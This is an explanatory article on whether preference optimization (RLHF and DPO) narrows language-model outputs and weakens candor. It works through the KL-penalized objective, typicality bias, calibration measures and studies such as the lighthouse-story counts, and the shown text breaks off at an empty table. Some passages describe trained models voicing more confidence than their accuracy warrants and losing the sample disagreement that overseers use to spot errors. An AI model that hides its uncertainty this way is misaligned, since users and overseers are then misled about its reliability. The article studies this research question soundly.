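# Does preference optimization trade candor and idiosyncrasy for polish?

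## What is preference optimization, and what might it cost?

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on judgments, made by people or by another model, about which of two answers is better. Developers apply it late in training, when they turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Its main forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Critics argue that it makes answers more polished but also makes models write alike and express more confidence than their accuracy warrants. In their view, the fluent text hides doubt that someone checking the work would want to see.

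An invented example shows the complaint. Suppose somebody asks a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, why their tomato leaves are curling. Four runs might give "Too much water, mine did that in June", "Heat. They'll uncurl by evening if that's it", "No idea honestly, could be a virus, are the edges yellow?", and "Anyone else getting this on peppers?" An assistant built from the same base model might answer all four times, in nearly the same words, that tomato leaves usually curl because of uneven watering and that deep, regular watering will fix it. That answer is tidier and probably more useful to most gardeners, and it loses nothing by omitting the question about peppers. But it also omits heat and viruses as possible causes, and the admission of not knowing.

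A simpler version of this contrast appears when models are asked for random numbers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, collected 1,500 replies per model to a request for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, spread its replies fairly evenly, with a mild lean toward 7. Meta's assistant version replied 7 most of the time. However, a base model often needs a specially built prompt to give a coherent answer, and Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, warn that this difference in prompting complicates any direct comparison with an assistant.

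### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained on a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on about six trillion tokens. Its developers published the data and checkpoints from every stage. A base model continues whatever text it receives. If one question often follows another on web forums, the model may well respond to a question with another question.

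Everything after this is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early assistant, on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired contractors. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million examples, for which other models wrote the reasoning and answers.

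The next step is to collect preference data. At OpenAI, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Any two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, so the data contained a good deal of disagreement.

In RLHF, these comparisons train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number estimating how much raters would like that answer. The language model then answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels). The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the preference pairs.

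Many recent pipelines add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model is given problems with a checkable result, such as a mathematical answer or code that has to pass tests, and the reward comes from the check. At least in the pure form of RLVR, raters' taste does not affect the reward.

Real pipelines are less tidy. For Olmo 3's reasoning line, Ettinger and colleagues built the "preference" pairs without a rater. For each of 200,000 prompts, they took a strong model's answer as the winner and a much weaker model's answer as the loser. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the general chat line used 125,000 pairs of that kind, another 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 drawn from longer conversations. In the reasoning line's reinforcement learning stage, about a fifth of the 105,000 prompts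 were general chat, and a language model graded the answers. So taste may still influence training in a pipeline described as using "RLVR".

### The objective

Both RLHF and DPO usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns scores into the odds of winning a comparison:

P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, r(x, A) is the reward of answer A, and exp is the exponential function. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and about 95% when it is higher by 3. A reward model is trained to find the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. These rewards don't show why raters chose an answer, so an answer chosen for its accuracy and another chosen equally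 often for its confident tone get the same reward.

The language model then has to earn reward without straying too far from where it began:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x))

In this formula π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The starting model, normally the one that SFT produced, is π₀. E stands for the average over training prompts and over answers that π generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the same answers; it is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of each unit of divergence, so a larger β means a stronger pull back toward the starting model. (Notation varies. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, put 1/β in the same place, and their β therefore runs the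 other way.)

Suppose the starting model gives four answers with equal probability and training moves all the probability onto one of them. The divergence is log 4, or about 1.39. At β = 0.05, a value used in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is about 0.07 units of reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with a reward lead that small would win about 52% of comparisons, so a fairly slight preference for one answer is enough to offset the penalty.

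According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL penalty preserves variety and keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on the few that tie for the top, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy keeps some of the starting model's variety. How much it keeps depends on β and on the gaps in reward.

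DPO targets the same optimum. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) and trains the model so that the preferred responses in the data score higher than the rejected ones.

### Three separate claims

The complaint about preference optimization bundles together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

The idiosyncrasy claim is that preference optimization makes a model's answers more alike. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* claims that outputs "start to sound the same" after preference learning. Mode collapse usually means that a model's answers concentrate on one or a few typical ones when many would be acceptable.

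The candor claim is that a model's stated confidence stops matching how often it is right. A model could give the same tomato answer every time and still be candid if it correctly added that watering explains about half of such cases. It could also give four different diagnoses, each with unwarranted certainty. It is not obvious in advance that training on preferences pushes models toward overconfidence, since Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining faults.

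The oversight claim is that overseers, the people or models that check a model's work, lose information they use. One common check asks the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested how post-training affects this check. With the base version of Qwen3-14B, all the sampled answers fell into a single group on 1.0% of questions; with the assistant version, this happened on 28.5%. The check is useless on such questions because a wrong answer repeated ten times shows no more disagreement than a right one. The result applies to post-training as a whole and to only one kind of check. An overseer who runs the code or looks up the fact doesn't depend on disagreement between samples.

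### Measuring variety

Researchers measure variety either within one prompt or across prompts. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. To measure variety within a prompt, they scored each set of 16 answers and averaged the scores. For variety across prompts, they pooled the first answer to every prompt and scored the pool. Low variety across prompts is harder to justify because the questions differ, and Kirk and colleagues interpret it as a sign that a model uses one style regardless of input.

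The scores measure different kinds of variety. Lexical variety, which Kirk and colleagues call syntactic variety, is variety in wording. A typical measure counts the distinct runs of one to five words and corrects for length. Semantic variety is variety in meaning. To measure it, a separate model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs. Kirk and colleagues also measured logical variety, which rises when answers contradict each other and falls when one implies another. Stylistic variety covers tone, layout, sentence length and habits such as stock openings, and it can disappear while the content stays varied.

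To see how a semantic score works, suppose that two of four answers blame overwatering for the tomato leaves, one blames heat and one blames a virus. For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 when two answers name the same cause and 0 otherwise (real embeddings give values in between). One of the six pairs matches, so the average similarity is 1/6 and the semantic variety is 0.83. Now suppose that after training the four answers are "too much water", "you've been overdoing the hose", "the roots are drowning" and "let the soil dry out between waterings". All six pairs match, so semantic variety is 0, though the wording is as varied as before. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found this pattern in story writing, where vocabulary became richer and content became more similar.

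Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi Score, which measures variety as an effective number of distinct answers. It ranges from 1, when all answers are the same, to the number of answers drawn. In the tomato example, the score falls from about 2.8 to 1.

*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the prediction of single tokens from variety in whole outputs. A model may assign similar probabilities to "usually" and "often" as the next word, yet give the same advice about watering whichever word it uses.

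### Measuring confidence

A model can express confidence through epistemic markers or, when asked, as a percentage. Epistemic markers are phrases that show how sure the speaker is, either hedges ("maybe", "I think") or strengtheners ("I'm certain", "definitely"). The model also assigns probabilities to its possible answers, which researchers can read directly or estimate by drawing many samples. These three measures of confidence can disagree. For example, a model might write "definitely" before an answer to which it assigns a probability of 55%.

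A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

| Confidence | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
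|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

Each group contains half the questions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points, usually written 0.15. The model is overconfident in both groups.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A second model that attaches 60% confidence to all ten answers, and gets six of them right, has an ECE of zero, but an overseer can't use its confidence to pick out the four mistakes. The first model's confidence does help. If we draw one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure is the AUROC, which is 50% for a signal no better than chance. The candor and oversight claims depend to different degrees on calibration and on this ability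 to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Confidence is harder to score when it is expressed in words rather than numbers, because someone first has to decide how often answers marked "probably" should be correct. A simpler test is whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones.

### Narrowing that developers want

Preference optimization is meant to remove some variety. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should learn about the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in roughly half of its answers, as it would tend to do if it faithfully imitated human text.

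The gains from training are large, too. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. These figures reflect the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, not the effect of preferences alone. But they show that a base model's variety includes a lot of error, so we can't tell from a fall in a diversity score alone whether the missing answers were any good.

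To tell whether training has removed mistakes or useful variety, Karouzos and colleagues use tasks with checkable answers and compute semantic variety twice, once over all 16 outputs and once over only the correct ones. If variety falls in the full set but holds steady among correct answers, training has mostly removed mistakes. If it also falls among correct answers, training has probably removed something valuable. Poems and responses to moral dilemmas can't be filtered for correctness this way, so which of the missing answers were worth keeping is a matter of judgment.

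It also matters whether a user can still get the missing answers by asking. Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model's default from its steerability, which is how well it adopts another viewpoint or style on request. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. A user can correct a narrow default like this with one sentence of explanation, provided that the model can still act on it.

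## Why would training on preferences narrow what a model says?

The objective behind RLHF and DPO has an exact solution, so we can work out how a perfectly trained model would behave, and how much variety it would keep, without testing a real one. Both depend on the rewards, the starting model and β, and theorists disagree about which of these contributes most to mode collapse.

### The model that training aims for

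For a single prompt (dropping x to keep the formulas short), the best possible model under the KL-penalized objective is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's new probability is its probability under the starting model, π₀(y), multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), which grows with the answer's reward r(y), and divided by Z. Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

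The proof is short, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a clean version. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. If we put this into the objective, the starting model cancels out:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, so the objective is highest when the last KL term is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to pulling the model toward this fixed target.

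Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since it runs over every possible text. It cancels, however, when we compare two answers:

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] · exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

Training multiplies the odds between two answers by the exponential of their reward gap divided by β.

Suppose the starting model answers the tomato question plainly 70% of the time ("Your leaves are curling because of uneven watering") and with a hedge 30% of the time ("It's probably uneven watering, though a virus can look the same"). Raters slightly prefer the plain answer, so its reward is 0.2 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the plain answer would win about 55% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a plain answer by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises them from 2.3:1 to about 17:1. The plain answer then appears about 94.5% of the time, and the hedge falls from 30% to about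 5.5%. At β = 0.05 the plain share would be 99.2%, and at β = 1 it would be 74%.

The formula predicts that training will amplify any mild preference, including one for hedged answers. If the hedged version had the lead of 0.2, the same training would raise the share of hedged answers from 30% to about 76%.

Training can also make hedges rarer without removing all the information they carry. Suppose hedging lowers the reward by 0.2 on every question, and β is again 0.1. On a hard question where the starting model hedged 90% of the time, the trained model would still hedge about 55% of the time. On an easy question where the starting model hedged 10% of the time, the trained model would hedge 1.5% of the time. Someone who sampled many answers could still tell the hard question from the easy one. But most people read one answer, and their chance of getting an unhedged reply to the hard question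 has risen from 10% to 45%.

### From a small majority to near-total dominance

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe a case where 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A reward model that captures this split perfectly gives the majority's answer a slightly higher reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, that small difference is enough for training to eliminate the other answer.

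They use a standard called preference matching, in which a model gives each answer in proportion to raters' preference for it, so a 51–49 split among raters becomes a 51–49 split among outputs. They want this only for prompts without a single correct answer. For two answers that the starting model gives equally often, the KL-penalized optimum meets the standard when β = 1. With a smaller β, the odds that the trained model gives the majority's answer are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. The table shows the resulting share of outputs that give the majority's answer.

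| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These are realistic values of β for DPO. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives about 0.1 as the usual choice, and in its tests standard DPO scored best on benchmarks at about 0.02 and deteriorated quickly below that. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Xiao and colleagues point out that a learned reward model is often poorly scaled, and that a β other than 1 may then partly correct the error.

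A larger β doesn't solve the whole problem, because the starting model already favors some answers. Suppose it favors one answer by 99 to 1 and only 30% of raters prefer that answer. Even at β = 1, the optimal model gives that answer about 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues drew two answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open-weight models. The starting models' relative probabilities were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that answer length explains much of this. Each extra token lowers the probability of an exact text, so a short answer can be far more probable than a long one regardless of content. Their measurement therefore shows strong leanings between exact wordings, but is weaker evidence of leanings between ideas.

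Dropping the starting model from the objective is not a simple fix. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a plain bonus for spreading probability, OPT-1.3B produced text that barely resembled language. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is per token, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. Nonsensical texts far outnumber sensible ones, and the reward model had never learned to score the nonsensical ones.

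### Is the target narrow by design?

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π\* as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and π\* is the revised distribution. They think this describes RLHF better than reward maximization does. Maximizing reward alone makes text repetitive and less fluent, whereas methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it moves the model toward a target distribution.

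In the Bayesian reading, a small β counts the same evidence many times. The factor exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 training treats the raters' 55–45 preference for the plain tomato answer as ten independent pieces of evidence for it. Counting the preference once would have raised the plain answer's probability from 70% to 74%. Bayes' rule justifies the form of the target but not counting the evidence ten times, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

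GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They assume perfect optimization and unlimited computing power, and ask whether the target itself is diverse, meaning that it gives all high-reward answers a high probability. They find that with common settings, it often is not.

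A weak penalty is one such setting. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common in reinforcement learning, the higher-reward answer becomes exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as probable as the other. The other answer is still possible in principle, but in practice the model will never produce it.

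Their other case is equal rewards, which is typical of RLVR, where every correct answer might earn 1 and every wrong answer 0. The relative odds of two correct answers then stay the same as in the starting model. If the starting model gave one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the optimal model will too, whatever the value of β. It is debatable whether to call this collapse, because training has only removed the wrong answers, and any narrowness among the correct ones was there before. The weak-penalty case matters more for preference optimization, since a reward model that outputs a continuous score will rarely give two answers exactly the same score.

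When answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which is more probable after training. GX-Chen and colleagues constructed an example with a familiar answer (reward 0.75, starting log probability about −4.05) and a rarer one (reward 1.0, starting log probability about −5.95). The two should be equally probable when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In their simulation, the familiar answer was more probable at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10, as predicted. Lowering β can therefore make an unusual answer more probable than a familiar one if the reward model rates it higher.

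One proposed remedy was to reverse the penalty. The usual KL(π ‖ π₀), called reverse KL, is reputed to settle on one peak of a distribution, while forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), is reputed to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from fitting simple shapes, such as one bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. A flexible model can match a two-peaked target with either. Forward KL has a different optimum, π(y) = β · π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is slightly above the highest reward and is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Like the reverse KL optimum, it leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged and concentrates on the highest-reward answers as β shrinks.

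The direction of the penalty still matters. Both directions produce concentrated targets, but a forward penalty leaves much more probability on unusual answers. In the tomato example at β = 0.1, it would give the plain answer 89% of the time, compared with 94.5% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, the hedge would appear in about 1.4% of replies, compared with roughly one in a billion under the usual penalty.

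*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a formal counterargument. It proves that if the starting model gives every answer a nonzero probability, the penalized optimum does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be tiny. In the tomato example at β = 0.02, the hedge would turn up about once in 51,000 replies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more accurate account, in which maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty opposes it with a strength that somebody has to tune.

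### When raters prefer the familiar

Amplification requires a reward gap between responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference data supply one almost everywhere because of typicality bias, their term for people's tendency to like familiar text. This bias fits older findings in psychology that people come to like things they encounter often and judge easily processed text to be truer and better.

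Their model splits the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_base(y)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is for the task, and α is the weight that raters put on familiarity. (The full model also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels.) The log probability under a base model is a proxy for familiarity, since a base model learns to give ordinary text a high probability.

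If the base model is also the starting model, putting this reward into the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training simply raises their base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Any power above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. In a task like joke writing, where many answers are about equally good, familiarity breaks the tie.

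Suppose "too much water" and "heat" are equally good answers to the tomato question, and the base model gives them 60% and 40% of the time. Let α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, so that the power is 6.7. The odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5^6.7, or about 15 to 1, so the trained model answers "too much water" 94% of the time. Familiarity raised that answer's reward only 0.23 above the reward for "heat", enough for it to be preferred in about 56% of comparisons. An equally good answer that the base model gave a twelfth as often as "too much water" would end up about 17 million times less likely than "too much water".

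Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. For each answer, they computed the average log probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more probable answer in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 for Llama and 0.65 for GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

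*Verbalized Sampling* reports in an appendix that when one answer's lead in average log probability grew by one standard deviation, the odds that raters found it more helpful rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. Running the analysis on all 28,283 pairs, and adjusting for differences in correctness instead of matching on it, gave slightly smaller values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

Another check in the appendix provides weaker evidence. Across four preference datasets, five base models each gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52% to 62% of cases. The pairs weren't matched for correctness, so the result could arise because good answers are also more probable. GPT-4, not people, labeled one of the datasets.

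Even the matched test doesn't rule out this explanation. Two answers with the same correctness score can differ in clarity, completeness or grammar, and base models may well give clearer text a higher probability. Some of the regression's familiarity effect could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing. That would still be a preference for polish, but not a bias in the sense Zhang and colleagues intend.

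The tomato calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect. The formula uses the log probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total, so at β = 0.1 the power would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. The effect could still matter, because long texts differ enormously in total log probability. An odds ratio of 1.42 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35, and at β = 0.1 that gap multiplies an answer's odds by about 33. But these figures come from ratings on HelpSteer's scale, and a reward model trained on other data could have a very different one.

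The formula also assumes that the penalty pulls toward the same base model used to measure familiarity. In most pipelines, the penalty pulls toward a model that has already gone through SFT. The familiarity factor is then the base model's probability raised to the power α/β, multiplied by the SFT model's probability. Answers that SFT had made rare would start at a further disadvantage.

### Does real training reach the target?

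All these results describe π\*, which a real model may never reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between training that goes wrong because developers defined a bad target and training that fails to reach a good one. A model that misses the target can be more or less varied than the theory predicts. Stopping early, for example, leaves the model closer to where it started. Xiao and colleagues accept that this reduces the bias toward majorities, though the target stays the same.

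A network's limited flexibility can narrow its answers further. Dymetman studies rewards of 0 or 1, where the ideal model as β approaches zero gives only correct answers and keeps the starting model's balance among them. If no setting of the network produces exactly that model, training can only approximate it, and a small β favors accuracy over breadth.

His toy example has five outputs, three of them correct. One candidate is correct 93% of the time and closely follows the ideal balance. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Calculating the objective from his numbers gives the narrow candidate a higher score whenever β is below about 0.064, because its five extra points of accuracy then outweigh the loss of nearly all the variety. The example concerns RLVR, but the same trade-off can arise with any reward when the model can't match its target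 exactly.

DPO has a further problem with small datasets. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an answer that wins every recorded comparison against another. The Bradley-Terry formula can give a 100% win rate only if the reward gap is infinite. The optimum then gives the losing answer zero probability, however large β is. The guarantee that every answer stays possible assumes finite rewards, so it no longer holds.

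Such clean sweeps happen easily. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another and a dataset contains three independent comparisons of the two, there is a 51% chance that all three favor the more popular answer. With one comparison per pair, the recorded win rate is always 0% or 100%. RLHF has some protection because reward models in practice don't fit the data perfectly, so their scores stay finite and the penalty still has an effect. DPO skips the reward model and loses that protection, though developers can still limit the damage by stopping training early.

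DPO's updates can also remove answers that nobody rejected. A language model turns internal scores into probabilities that must add up to 1. When a training step makes one output less likely, the scores of the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable output gains most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is stronger when the rejected output was already improbable.

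Suppose four possible next words have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last. After one large step (a step size of 1), the probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The rejected word lost less than one percentage point, but the leading word gained ten. Most of that gain came from the two middle words, which no rater had compared with anything. The closed-form optimum would have left the relative probabilities of the first three words unchanged.

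DPO also raises the probability of the preferred answer, which can offset some of this. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes cases where that isn't enough, and the preferred, rejected and unrelated answers all become less probable while outputs that were already likely become even more likely. Similar damage may be one reason standard DPO did badly at very small β in the *GAW-PO* tests. The paper's proposed explanation is that training penalizes good words because they occur in rejected answers. The tests measured benchmark scores, not variety, so they support this account of narrowing only indirectly.

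### Causes in the data and causes in the objective

Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as more fundamental than flaws in the algorithm because it would narrow a model even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimization. Xiao and colleagues argue that the objective would favor majorities too heavily even if the rewards captured human preferences exactly. Both claims can be true, and in Zhang and colleagues' formula the two causes multiply each other. The power is 1 + α/β, where α comes from the raters and β from the developer.

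For the two tied tomato answers that began at 60% and 40%, raters with no preference for familiar answers (α = 0) would leave the split unchanged at any β. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, the leading answer would rise only to 65%. Reaching 94% requires both the bias and the weak penalty. When answers aren't tied, the objective can narrow the output without typicality bias, because it amplifies any preference, including a sensible one.

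The causes also respond differently to the obvious remedies.

| Cause | More comparisons from the same raters | Larger β |
|---|---|---|
| Raters favor familiar text | No help; the reward model learns the bias more precisely | Weakens the effect |
| The objective amplifies majorities | No help | Weakens the effect |
| The starting model already leans one way | No help | Preserves the lean |
| DPO treats a few unanimous comparisons as certain | Helps, if raters judge the same pairs repeatedly | No help at the optimum |

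Disagreement among raters is partly a problem with the data and partly a problem with the training objective. A 55–45 split between a plain answer and a hedged one could mean that every rater is nearly indifferent, or that 55% always prefer the plain answer and 45% always prefer the hedged one. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same reward gap in both cases, so training pushes toward the plain answer just as hard in the second case, where almost half of users would object to it.

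Unlike preference optimization, SFT trains a model to match the distribution of its example answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the probability that two answers to the same prompt match. They prove that the model's probability differs from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from target to model. If that divergence is 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

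With too few examples, SFT can leave a model less varied or more varied than its target, but this gap in variety must close as the fit improves. The same bound applies to preference optimization with π\* as the target. Better training then brings the model closer to π\*, which may itself be far narrower than the range of answers people would give. Skobelev and colleagues therefore treat the narrowing built into preference objectives as separate from sampling error, and note that it persists however much preference data developers collect.

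## How much variety do trained models lose in their writing and ideas?

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four language models and found a lighthouse in 51.2% of them. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small reasoning version of Olmo 3. Each model received five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times apiece. The word "keeper" appeared in 48.1% of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5%, and more than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor.

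"Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021, and "lighthouse" was about 550 times as frequent. Amateur stories on Reddit had rates similar to the novels'. These comparisons are needed because Hamilton and Mimno chose the words for being the most common names, jobs and places in the generated stories, and any large collection has some most common words. Bakers and mayors, for example, aren't rare in ordinary fiction either.

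### Where the lighthouses came from

Since the study included no base models, the counts alone don't show that training caused the sameness. Hamilton and Mimno therefore searched Olmo 3's published training data for the 11 words. They found very few in the pretraining text, even in its fiction. The stories in the post-training data had more. "Elias" occurred there 53 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in the novels and 2,428 in the generated stories.

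| Stage of Olmo 3's post-training | Stories in the data | Stories with one of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The share is highest in the two stages that push a model toward higher-scoring answers. We would expect this if preference data had taught the models to write about lighthouses, but it is far from proof.

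Most of the stories with these words are in the SFT data, because that stage has many more stories. Where the data paired a preferred answer with a rejected one, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred one. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs would do little to train the model to favor lighthouses. And because the preferred answers for Olmo 3's reasoning line came from a stronger model and not from raters' choices, lighthouses in those answers might mean only that the stronger model already used them often, which would leave the origin of the habit unexplained.

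Researchers could settle much of this by removing the 3,000 or so stories and training again, or by counting lighthouses in the output of checkpoints from before and after DPO. Hamilton and Mimno did neither. They guess that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and fall back on whatever looks safest, but they leave that for future work.

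Preference optimization could still explain the lighthouse stories even though few appear in the data, because its objective can amplify a rare habit. Suppose that after SFT a model used one of the 11 words in 3% of its stories, the same share as in the SFT data. Raising this to 88.3% means multiplying the odds by about 244. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.55 is enough to do this, and a story with that lead would win only about 63% of comparisons. Nobody has checked whether reward models give lighthouse stories such a lead.

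The prompt "Write a story" also gives unusually little direction. A person answering on the spot might use a stock idea too, although a thousand people would probably come up with many different ones. Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behavior with more complex prompts, but they give no figures.

### Continuing a published story

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models much more text to work from. They cut published stories off at 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of their length, had models write the rest, and compared the results with the author's own ending. Most of the stories (3,023) came from *The New Yorker*, and the 40% openings of these averaged roughly 1,100 words. Another 230 came from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The models were four successive checkpoints of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter chat line: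 the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each wrote five continuations per opening.

The researchers looked at theme, emotion and style. For theme, they converted each sentence into an embedding, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of those distances by their mean. The score is high for a story that lingers on one subject and then jumps to another, and low for one that shifts by the same amount with every sentence. For emotion, they used a classifier to label each sentence. For style, they used embeddings that reflect how a text sounds more than what it is about, and measured how much these varied from story to story.

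| *New Yorker* stories | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
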